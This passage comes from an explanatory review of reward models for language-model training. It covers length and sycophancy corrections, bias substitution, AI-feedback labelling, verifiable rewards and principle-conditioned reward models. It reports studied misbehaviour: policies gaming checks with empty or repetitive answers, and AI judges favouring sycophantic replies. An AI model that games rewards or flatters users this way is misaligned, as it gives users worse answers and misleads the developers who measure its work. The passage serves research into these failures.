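Agreeing with the user is sometimes useful, however, because the user may be right about a question that the reward model would get wrong. The table gives simple averages over the four tests for two of the models.

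| Reward model | Favours a wrong suggestion: before | After | Favours a right suggestion it would otherwise miss: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 26% | 18% | 44% | 26% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 52% | 50% | 82% | 28% |

For the Allen Institute model, the correction removed most of the useful agreement and almost none of the harmful kind. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction in the activations as useful signals. The probe compares answers that agree with the user to answers that don't, but agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. To separate the two cases, a correction would also need to represent whether the user's suggestion is true.

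The other resistant bias is toward the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the median of the other nine, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction could correct this bias, because style is entangled with content and its effect varies from prompt to prompt. Part of the correlation may reflect quality rather than bias, since a reward model that scored only quality would also favor answers typical of a model that writes better than the others.

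### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest correction changes neither training nor activations. The developer subtracts a charge for each token from the finished score:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

With λ at 4, a 200-token answer loses 8 points. Like the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived, this length penalty requires only a way to detect the feature it penalizes, and a program can count tokens without error.

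Choosing the size of the penalty is difficult. If we score many answers, estimate how much the reward rises with length, and subtract that amount, we can create a bias where none existed. Suppose an easy question has answers of 100 and 200 words, both with a reward of 1, and a hard question has answers of 300 and 400 words, both with a reward of 3. Longer answers to the same question don't get higher rewards, but across all four answers the best-fitting line rises by 0.8 per 100 words. Subtracting this trend removes the overall correlation between reward and length, but the longer answer to each question then scores 0.8 below the shorter one. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both compare answers to the same prompt, so they would favour the shorter answer.

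Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem in a correction by Huang and colleagues, which fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction lowered the average size of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models then favoured shorter ones, and three had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On maths problems, the four models favoured longer answers more than before, and in one case best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

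### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a correction of exactly the right size can make a policy worse. Suppose the intended criterion is quality alone, but a reward model computes

quality + 0.5 × length + 0.4 × confidence.

Answer A is long and cautious, while answer B is short, sounds certain and is only half as good.

| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Original reward | Reward without the length term |
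|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The original reward ranks A first. Removing the length term, which is a real bias, puts B first, because the bonus for length had been offsetting the bonus for confidence. If the starting policy gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A more than 99% of the time before the correction and B 95% of the time after it. Average quality falls from 1.0 to about 0.52. Reducing the weight on length from 0.5 to 0.2 instead would have kept A ahead, 1.4 to 1.3.

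Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for when a correction aimed at one feature moves optimisation pressure onto other features correlated with it. They classify a correction's effects by comparing the optimal policy under the original reward with the one under the corrected reward. They check whether the average true reward changed and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one shifted.

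| Average true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The example is a harmful substitution. In a contaminated success, the policy improves overall but also becomes, say, more overconfident, which is easy to overlook because of the overall improvement. The outcome can also depend on the answers the developer used to estimate the bias, so a correction fitted to one set of judges may fail with another.

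### Why a fixed test can't settle the outcome

Researchers normally test reward models on a fixed set of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward, which nobody can observe in practice.

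The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy. Any test score depends only on the reward model, correction, true reward and test answers, so it is the same in all four. The reward model's output is length + confidence + quality, the true reward is quality, and the correction removes length. In the starting policy's answers, each feature follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and confidence is unrelated to quality.

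If length and quality have a correlation of ρ, rewarding length also raises quality when ρ is positive and lowers it when ρ is negative. When β = 1, the formula for the optimal policy gives an average quality of 1 + ρ before the correction and 1 after it, so the correction changes average quality by −ρ. The same reasoning applies to confidence.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
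|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correction stops the policy from favoring long answers. This helps in the first row, where long answers tend to be worse, but does harm in the last row, where they tend to be better.

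In the original proof, length and confidence have a correlation of +0.5, and the table reverses that sign. The correction in the proof makes confidence fall, which Lamparth and colleagues count as a shift onto another feature, although a developer would probably welcome it. Their definition is therefore broader than the word "substitution" suggests, but the table shows that the result doesn't depend on the sign.

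The theorem relies on the test answers differing from those of the starting policy. A developer who tests on the starting policy's own answers and knows β can estimate how the optimal policy will behave by weighting each answer by exp(r / β). Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable when the optimal policy favours answers that are rare in the sample. The theorem shows that a fixed test can be misleading, but not how often it is. Lamparth and colleagues cite one practical case, an experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

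### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with reinforcement learning. The reward was the Llama-based Skywork model's score minus the length penalty given above. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
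|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA consists of factual questions, and the policy writes its own answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

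Training without a length penalty left confidence and accuracy at the level of the starting policy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. Lamparth and colleagues say that optimisation shifted from length to confidence, because penalising length discourages hedging and reward models treat the absence of hedging as confidence. But stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers may have left the policy less room to work out a fact before stating it, which would make part of the loss an overcorrection.

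Fein and colleagues had found that the reward model used in this experiment already penalised padded maths solutions, so the added length penalty may have been unnecessary. Repeating the experiment with a reward model that clearly favours long answers would be a fairer test of length penalties in general.

Sycophancy did not change significantly in the experiment, although Lamparth and colleagues had found a reason to expect a change. They examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who described a personal conflict. Reddit users had judged all of these people to be in the wrong. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could favour sycophantic replies in such conversations.

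Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the methods. One of these two, the activation method of Fein and colleagues, still improved results for four of its five reward models. Another twelve report better policies but don't track other features that the correction might have shifted. The remaining thirteen don't measure the effect on a policy's true reward. None of the 30 reports enough to rule out substitution, and none measures confidence in the optimised policy's answers, although length corrections are likely to affect it. These omissions don't show that the corrections failed.

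### Testing the corrected reward on a policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction by its effect on a policy's answers. The developer runs best-of-N sampling or a short round of reinforcement learning with the original reward and again with the corrected one, then compares the answers. The comparison should cover at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. It should also use at least two starting policies from different families, because the proof shows that the outcome can depend on the starting policy alone.

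Two further checks take little effort. A correction usually changes the spread of the scores, which has the same effect on training as changing β, so the developer should report the spread before and after. If the true reward falls, the developer should also try the correction at partial strength. If some weaker version improves on the original reward, the correction was the right kind but too strong; otherwise, the feature probably carried information about quality.

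A second theorem is that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. This is true almost by definition, since the outcomes are defined by changes in the true reward and in the listed features. In practice, the test is limited by which features the developer lists and how well true reward can be measured. Lamparth and colleagues accept that it can rule out substitution only among the features measured. For maths or trivia, a program can check correctness, but for open-ended answers, someone has to judge whether quality improved, and the judge must not share the biases of the reward being tested. Verifying a correction may therefore require new human comparisons, even if making it does not.

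All of these methods require the developer to already know which feature the model rewards wrongly, and they leave the rest of the reward unchanged. None of them adds a criterion for a new task, such as brevity for the customer-service chatbot. A length penalty comes closest, because the developer can set a higher λ for the chatbot, but it penalizes a necessary safety warning as much as an empty pleasantry of the same length. The criterion for which extra sentences a customer needs has to come from somewhere other than the old reward model.

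## Rewards that need few or no new human labels

Human judgements made up 92% of the cost in the twenty-task budget, so a developer who needs a reward for a new criterion saves most by buying fewer judgements. The developer can have people label only the most useful pairs, use a language model to do the labelling, train without a separate reward model, or replace the reward model with an automatic check. Each option also changes the bias in the reward.

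### Choosing which pairs people label

In active learning, researchers use the current reward model to help choose the next pairs to label, instead of drawing them at random. They disagree about which pairs are most useful for training it. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends varied pairs with moderate differences in reward.

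The Bradley-Terry model shows why moderate differences between answers can be most informative. Suppose a reward gives each fact in an answer w points, and the developer wants to estimate w. If two answers differ by d facts and the one with more facts wins with probability p, one label provides d² × p × (1 − p) units of Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number. The table assumes w = 1.

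| Difference in facts | Chance that the fuller answer wins | Information about w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

Comparing two answers with the same number of facts provides no information about the value of a fact. Comparing two answers when one has five more facts provides little, because the result is almost certain in advance. Near-ties are informative when the answers differ a lot in ways that cancel out, for instance when one has more facts and the other is clearer.

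In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead look for pairs of answers with a large gap in quality, on the theory that a clear contrast matters more for training than how good either answer is. They draw answers to each prompt from a pool of 30 language models. An ensemble of small networks scores each answer, and the spread of its scores measures uncertainty. One of their methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair whose gap could plausibly be largest. Suppose answer A scores 1.0 give or take 0.5, B scores 0.8 give or take 1.5, and C scores 0.0 give or take 0.2. A has the larger expected lead over C, but B could score as high as 2.3 and C as low as −0.2. DeltaUCB picks B and C because that gap of 2.5 is the largest possible for any pair.

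The datasets built by Melikidze and colleagues trained models at least as well as conventionally chosen ones did, with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. Needing only one-sixth of the labels would cut the $780,000 for training labels in the twenty-task budget to $130,000. But they used a language model as the judge, and human judges may give less consistent answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) studies simulated control tasks, and in its test with real crowd labels, none of the active methods beat random selection. Those tasks are very different from chat, but the result is a reason to try active selection on a small batch before counting on the saving.

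Active selection can also reduce bias. In the earlier example of facts and padding, three reward functions ranked every pair in the dataset the same way but differed on a padded answer against an equally factual short one. An ensemble containing all three would be most uncertain about this pair, and a single label for it would start to separate them. This only works if the pool contains such pairs and the ensemble's members differ on them. If every member has learned to prefer length, the ensemble will be confidently wrong about these pairs, and a method that selects uncertain pairs will not select them for labeling.

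### Labels from a language model

Anthropic made AI feedback widely known in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a language model chose the less harmful of two answers using a list of written principles. The general approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The developer gives a language model the prompt, two answers and some instructions, and records its choice as the label. Careful developers randomise the order of the answers, repeat the comparison several times and use the most common choice.

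*Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that a model's label costs 10 to 100 times less than a full human annotation, and in one example it assumes 5 cents for the model's label and 50 cents for the human's. At 5 cents each, labelling the 200,000 training pairs in the twenty-task budget would cost $10,000.

They are also less accurate than human labels, especially on matters of taste. The Skywork team had different annotators relabel pairs that people had already verified with search engines and other tools. The table shows how often the new labels matched the verified ones.

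| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

Language models alone trailed unaided people by 6 points on objective pairs and by 13 on subjective ones. The figures in the last row are high partly because those models had seen examples labelled to the same standard as the test. A developer with a different standard would have to supply different examples.

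The direction of an AI judge's errors matters more than their number. Random errors shrink the gaps between scores but usually preserve the ranking. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three leading models chose the sycophantic version of an answer about 75% of the time or more, while people chose it about half the time. A reward model fitted to labels with a 75% preference would give sycophancy a bonus of log(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, while one fitted to the human labels would give it none. Collecting ten times as many AI labels would only make the estimate of this bonus more precise. Pooling labels from several models doesn't help either when they all share the same bias.

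Style misleads judges too. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, as a judge on RM-Bench, which varies style and correctness separately. The model was right on 70.3% of the easy pairs but only 51.7% of the hard ones, in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Larger judges do better overall, and on RMGAP the best one matched the best scalar model. Even so, a developer should run such a test on any judge before paying for a million of its labels.

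### How Skywork divided the work

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025) describes the most detailed attempt to combine the two kinds of labels. The Skywork team collected 40 million existing comparisons from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and used them to train eight scalar reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a user would want from the answer, and a guideline for judging it. Human annotators checked and edited these notes for a small "gold" set, then chose the better answer in each pair. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set, using up to eight similar gold pairs as examples.

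In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver pairs, tested it on the gold ones and used the results to decide what to label next. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar unlabelled pairs. If it was right but gave the correct choice a probability of only 55%, they retrieved four, and at 95% they retrieved one. People therefore labelled relatively few pairs, and their labels directed the models towards the kinds of pairs that the reward model judged poorly.

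The second stage used no human annotators. The team trained another reward model on the gold pairs alone and kept a public comparison only if this model agreed with the comparison's original label. Either the best reward model from the first stage or the panel of language models also had to agree with the label.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. At the team's estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, these cost no more than about $80,000. Some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay, so the true cost was higher.

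The ablations, in which the team removed or changed one part of the process at a time, show that data quality mattered more than quantity. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought almost no improvement over the original 80,000. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. The language models used for filtering were mostly from 2024 and 2025, so stronger ones might now narrow the difference.

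A second ablation shows how much the human annotators contributed. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, as in an ordinary preference dataset, their work raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With the written notes it reached 72.1, and with search engines and other tools 74.2. The three tests used different samples of pairs, which could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 points may not be real. These results support the complaint by Yu and colleagues that bare choices leave out too much, and suggest that spending more time on each pair can be a better use of money than collecting more pairs.

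The process reduced style bias, most clearly in the largest models. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 97.0% on easy pairs and 86.5% on hard ones, while the earlier 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.1% and 54.0%. The smallest Skywork model, trained on the same 26 million pairs, still scored only 54.8% on hard pairs, compared with 90.3% on easy ones. Fein and colleagues later found that models in this series penalise hedged answers and padded but correct solutions, so curation left or introduced biases that RM-Bench doesn't measure.

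Skywork's reward models also apply one general criterion. The annotators worked on objective, uncontroversial pairs first and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The team concedes that its guidelines may miss minority preferences. A company that wanted a reward for brief customer service replies could reuse the process but would have to verify its own gold pairs.

### Training without a separate reward model

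Direct preference optimisation doesn't train a separate reward model, but it still needs preference comparisons, and any bias in those labels carries over to the policy. In the earlier example, a 55% preference for the longer of two otherwise equal answers led to a policy that gave the longer one 98% of the time. Direct preference optimisation has the same optimal policy when it uses the same labels, β and starting policy.

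Avoiding reward model training also does little to reduce the cost in premise 5, because that training accounted for only $4,000 of the $1,362,000 budget. The method does avoid the cost of sampling and scoring new answers throughout reinforcement learning, which can be large, but the developer still pays for every label.

*Dr. SoW* (2024) adapts the implicit reward to label answers without human annotators. It scores each answer by the logarithm of a ratio, which is the answer's probability under a strong model divided by its probability under a weaker one. The paper reports that the resulting labels match or beat those from trained reward models and commercial models used as judges. But the ratio rises with anything the strong model does more often than the weaker one, so if the strong model also writes longer answers, longer answers can score higher.

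### Rewards read from token probabilities

Li and colleagues go further and take the reward from a single language model, without comparisons or extra training. Their argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an expert's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. They prove that a model trained to predict the next token has already solved one version of this problem. Its logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens, can serve as estimates of each token's long-run value. The reward for one token is then

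α × log π(token | text so far) + V(text so far) − V(text so far + token),

where π is the model's probability, α is a constant and V is a single value computed from all the logits at that point. When these rewards are added up over an answer, each V cancels against the next one, leaving

α × log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the reward ranks those answers by the probability the model assigns to them.

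That criterion is sensible only if the training text came from near-perfect experts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of such methods, also points out this assumption. A model can assign a higher probability to a popular misconception than to an unfamiliar truth. The sum also penalises length, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. With α at 1, an answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, gets −13.9 before the last term is added, and an answer of 40 such tokens gets −27.7. Li and colleagues assume in their analysis that all answers are the same length.

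With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method scored 70.2% on RM-Bench, slightly above the best trained reward model in the comparison. On the hard pairs, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance. The largest Skywork models have since passed 90% overall. The proof covers only models trained by next-token prediction, but Qwen's developers had also trained this model on preference data before releasing it, so its probabilities already reflected some of that data.

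The reward can follow an instruction, at least in an easy case. Li and colleagues used the four-domain dataset of Cheng and colleagues and put a description of the relevant role before each question. Average accuracy was 70.3%, compared with at least 77.9% when Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model for each domain. However, the descriptions came from the paper that had used roles to generate the answers. A model that recognises which text an instruction would produce has an advantage here that it wouldn't have with real users.

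In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five tests from 33.0 to 38.8. Favouring probable answers helps when a model usually reasons correctly but sometimes makes mistakes. It also strengthens the model's existing preferences. If the reward is log π and the same model is the starting policy, the optimal policy raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β, then rescales. If there are only two possible answers, with original probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more probable one rises to 69% when β is 1 and to 99% when β is 0.1. Li and colleagues acknowledge this danger of self-reinforcing bias and suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

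In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy for the average log-probability of its answers. The policy learned to repeat phrases, because repetition is easy to predict.

### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward comes from a program. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with a known one, and for a coding task it runs unit tests. Flattery and padding earn no extra reward because no person or model judges the style of the answer.

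Someone still has to supply the known answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses active learning to choose, during training, which problems to have labelled. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) replaces the known answers with a language model that gives a probability for each possible verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect". It uses about a hundred labels to remove the model's biases and match its stated confidence to its actual accuracy. Overall, a policy trained on this reward improved as much as one trained on the true answers. On 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed, it still improved, but by less than the policy trained on the true answers.

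Many tasks have no such check. Of the prompts Skywork classified, 40% concern code or mathematics, and not all of those have tests or a single right answer. Another 15% ask for advice or creative writing. A program can count the words in a reply about a phone battery, but it can't measure whether the reply helps.

Rewarding only what a program can check may make the rest of a response worse. Yoon and colleagues studied prompts that combine a request with a checkable constraint, such as including exactly five numbers. Language-model judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33 out of 10 for quality when the prompt had no constraint. With the five-number constraint added, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00.

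They then trained five versions of small open models with the check as the reward. The average rate of satisfied constraints rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. By the definition used here, this is a reward bias because the check gives an empty answer and a good one the same score, although the criterion is a good answer that also meets the constraint.

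The proposed remedy, CALIF, combines the check with a limited use of token probabilities. Before training, the starting policy answers each request twice, once with the constraint and once without. The developer then measures each answer's log-probability per token, given the request alone, and uses the two values as lower and upper limits. Suppose the limits are −1.4 and −0.9, and three new answers pass the check.

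| Average log-probability of the new answer | Likely fault | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | Ignores the request | 1 |
| −1.1 | None | 1.1 |
| −0.3 | Repeats itself | 0 |

With this reward, constraint satisfaction rose to 34.64%, a gain less than half as large as with the check alone, and quality held at 4.59. The models beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons on broader tests of instruction following, compared with 14 of 45 for models trained with the check alone. A language model rated the quality of the answers, so these results depend partly on the kind of judge that verifiable rewards are meant to avoid. CALIF also assumes that the starting policy answers the request well, which may not be true for a new task.

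### The four approaches compared

The approaches can be combined, as in Skywork's pipeline and in CALIF. The table treats each one on its own.

| Approach | Human labels needed | Bias removed | Bias added | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which pairs people label | Fewer, perhaps one-sixth, though that figure comes from model labels | Spurious features that the ensemble is unsure about | Neglect of features about which the ensemble is wrongly confident | Any task that people can judge |
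| AI feedback | None, or a small verified set to guide the judge | Some factual errors and slips by annotators | The judge's preferences for style and agreement | Tasks whose criterion the judge can apply |
| No separate reward model | A full dataset for direct preference optimisation; none for token probabilities | None with direct preference optimisation; new annotators' biases with token probabilities | With token probabilities, a preference for common, short or repetitive answers | Tasks with comparisons, or tasks that the model's training text covers well |
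| Verifiable rewards | No comparisons, but known answers or tests | Annotators' and judges' preferences for style | Neglect of everything outside the check | Mathematics, code and countable constraints |

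## Reward models that follow a written principle

A developer who uses a language model as a judge can change the criterion by rewriting the judge's instructions. Yu and colleagues train a reward model to work in the same way. An ordinary reward model computes score(prompt, answer). Theirs computes

score(principle, prompt, answer),

where the principle is a criterion in ordinary language, such as "prefer the shortest answer that solves the problem".

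In the battery example, both products had to share the same scores. With a principle as an extra input, the reward model can score the short answer one point higher than the other answer for the customer-service chatbot and one point lower for the research assistant. To change which answer the model prefers, the developer writes a new sentence instead of buying new comparisons.

Written principles can also reduce bias, though less directly. Suppose a training set contains each pair of answers twice, once with a principle that asks for brevity and once with one that asks for detail. The longer answer wins 30% of the time under the first principle and 70% under the second. Overall it wins half the time, so length alone no longer predicts the label, and the reward model can lower its loss only by using the principle. This works only for features that some principles favour and others don't.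 If confident answers win 60% of the time under every principle, the reward model can still learn a bonus for confidence.

### SALMON

*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early reward model of this kind. It takes a prompt, an answer and a list of judging principles, and outputs a single number. Most of the labels came from a language model. For each prompt, the starting policy wrote two answers and then chose between them under one principle at a time. The strength of each choice was the log-probability of choosing answer A minus that of choosing answer B, averaged over both orders of presentation.

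Each training example combined several randomly chosen principles, some in a negative version, and the principle with the strongest preference decided the label. Suppose answer A is ahead by 2.0 on concision and answer B is ahead by 0.5 on honesty. A wins if both principles are in their normal form, but B wins if the concision principle is reversed, so the same pair can carry either label. The negative principles were not always true opposites. The negative concision principle is that the answer should avoid addressing the task, which is different from being long.

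Sun and colleagues used the principles to handle changes in the policy during training. Their policy had learned to give general advice instead of concrete solutions, praise its own answers, and add needless examples after solving a maths problem. Bai and colleagues had handled such changes by collecting new comparisons every week. Sun and colleagues instead wrote a principle against each habit and kept the same reward model. They describe the added principles as markedly effective and illustrate them with examples.

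The finished policy scored 7.37 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, up from 6.91 before reinforcement learning. Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat, which is based on the same language model and used more than a million human comparisons, scored 6.88. Sun and colleagues list their system as using no human preference labels, but they had first trained its reward model on 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic. Their results suggest that a developer can redirect a reward model with written principles, but not that the reward model can be trained without any human comparisons. Sun and colleagues released neither the reward model nor its training data, and Yu and colleagues complain that nobody had studied how well it followed unfamiliar principles.

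### How RewardAnything learns to use a principle

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand, in five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. Examples include using clear language without jargon and gently teasing the user about their question. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing.

The training prompts came from a public Skywork dataset, without its answers and labels. For each combination of a prompt and a principle, language models wrote up to ten answers intended to follow the principle. Four other models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then each scored every answer from 1 to 5 and ranked the whole list.

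An algorithm merged the four rankings. It goes through the judges' rankings one at a time, finds in each the longest series of answers whose order at least three judges support, and keeps the longest of these. The published pseudocode then adds the leftover answers at the end, which can produce odd labels. Suppose all four judges place answers A and B above C, and C above D, but split evenly over A and B. The algorithm keeps A, C and D, then puts B last, although every judge had B in the top two.

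The process produced about 4,000 lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, without human labels. The reward model, RewardAnything, started as Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model that can reason in writing before it answers. During training it wrote 20 evaluations of each list, each with some reasoning, a score for every answer and a ranking. Reinforcement learning then made the better evaluations more probable. The reward for an evaluation was

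0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × format.

Accuracy measures how close the evaluation is to the merged judgement, and it penalises large mistakes more than small ones. If answers A, B and C should score 5, 2 and 1, swapping A and B brings a larger penalty than swapping B and C. The format term rewards evaluations that include reasoning, score every answer and give a ranking that matches the scores.

The last requirement doesn't always hold, even in the paper's own example. The principle calls for gentle teasing, and the user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave 1 point to a serious refusal and 2 points to a playful answer that began to list tools and steps, but it ranked the refusal higher. A developer would get a different reward depending on whether the training code used the scores or the ranking. RewardAnything gave the top score of 5 to an answer that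 joked about distractions and disguises before advising against theft, ahead of a witty refusal that suggested legal alternatives.

### Results on RM-Bench

Yu and colleagues first tested RewardAnything on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer in a hard pair has the more attractive style. They gave it a principle that put factual accuracy above presentation and length, and gave the other reward models the same text as a system prompt.

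| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork scalar model, 8 billion parameters | 89.3% | 52.6% | 36.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 69.5% | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, without special training | 76.4% | 74.4% | 2.0 |
| RewardAnything | 89.4% | 84.4% | 5.0 |

RewardAnything beats the scalar model by 31.8 points on hard pairs, but Qwen3-8B, given the principle without the special training, already beats it by 21.8. Qwen3-8B was also nearly as accurate on hard pairs as on easy ones, so it had little style bias for the training to remove. The training instead improved accuracy on all pairs. Yu and colleagues report no RM-Bench result for Qwen3-8B without the principle, so it is unclear how much of its performance came from the principle and how much from its ability to reason.

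*RewardAnything* also claims the best overall result on RM-Bench, at 86.4%. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, NVIDIA, September 2025) points out that this figure was calculated with the wrong formula. RM-Bench gives equal weight to chat, maths, code and safety, where RewardAnything scored 76.7%, 90.3%, 75.2% and 90.2%. The average is 83.1%, slightly below the 83.9% of RM-R1, an earlier and larger generative model. On hard pairs, RewardAnything's corrected score of 81.5% is still ahead of RM-R1's 76.7%.

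Reward models can also get such a result without a written principle. The largest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, a scalar model that takes no principle, scored 86.5% on hard pairs one month later.

### Results on RABench

To test models on unfamiliar principles, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, RABench, from the 50 principles they had held back. They produced the rankings the same way as the training data. Two people then checked each ranking, and the benchmark includes only those both accepted. It contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. The table includes ablations of RewardAnything.

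| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything, without written reasoning at test time | 73.9% |
| RewardAnything, trained on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| Best scalar model tested | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, without special training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
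| RewardAnything, trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

Without special training, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as RewardAnything. Both were among the four judges that produced the labels, so their scores partly measure agreement with their own judgements. RewardAnything has a similar advantage, because it was trained to reproduce the merged judgement of the same four models. The human check only partly fixes this, since approving a finished ranking is easier than producing one. If all four judges favour flattery, that bias can pass into the labels and then into the reward. The result does show that a small model can imitate much larger ones on principles it did not see in training.

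The version without principles had no information about the criterion but still ranked 67.4% of pairs correctly, so RABench scores should not be compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It probably beat guessing because all the answers in a list were attempts to follow the same principle, and answers from stronger language models tend to win whatever the principle is. Access to the principle therefore adds 14.5 points, less than half of the difference between guessing and 81.9%. On RMGAP, by contrast, a fixed ranking does no better than guessing.

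The gain of 10.6 points over the untrained Qwen3-8B may also be partly due to formatting. Yu and colleagues report Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, which equals 2 × accuracy − 1 when there are no ties. For RewardAnything, this formula gives 0.64, close to the reported 0.65. For Qwen3-8B, it gives 0.43, but the reported value is 0.53, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 76%. One explanation is that some of Qwen3-8B's evaluations were incomplete or unreadable, and were counted as errors in the accuracy but left out of τ. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. If this explanation is right, training improved the judgements themselves by only about 5 points.

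Training Qwen3-8B by imitation made it worse. Yu and colleagues say this version resembles SALMON, but SALMON's reward model outputs a number without writing an evaluation, so the ablation provides little evidence about that design.

### Training a policy with one principle

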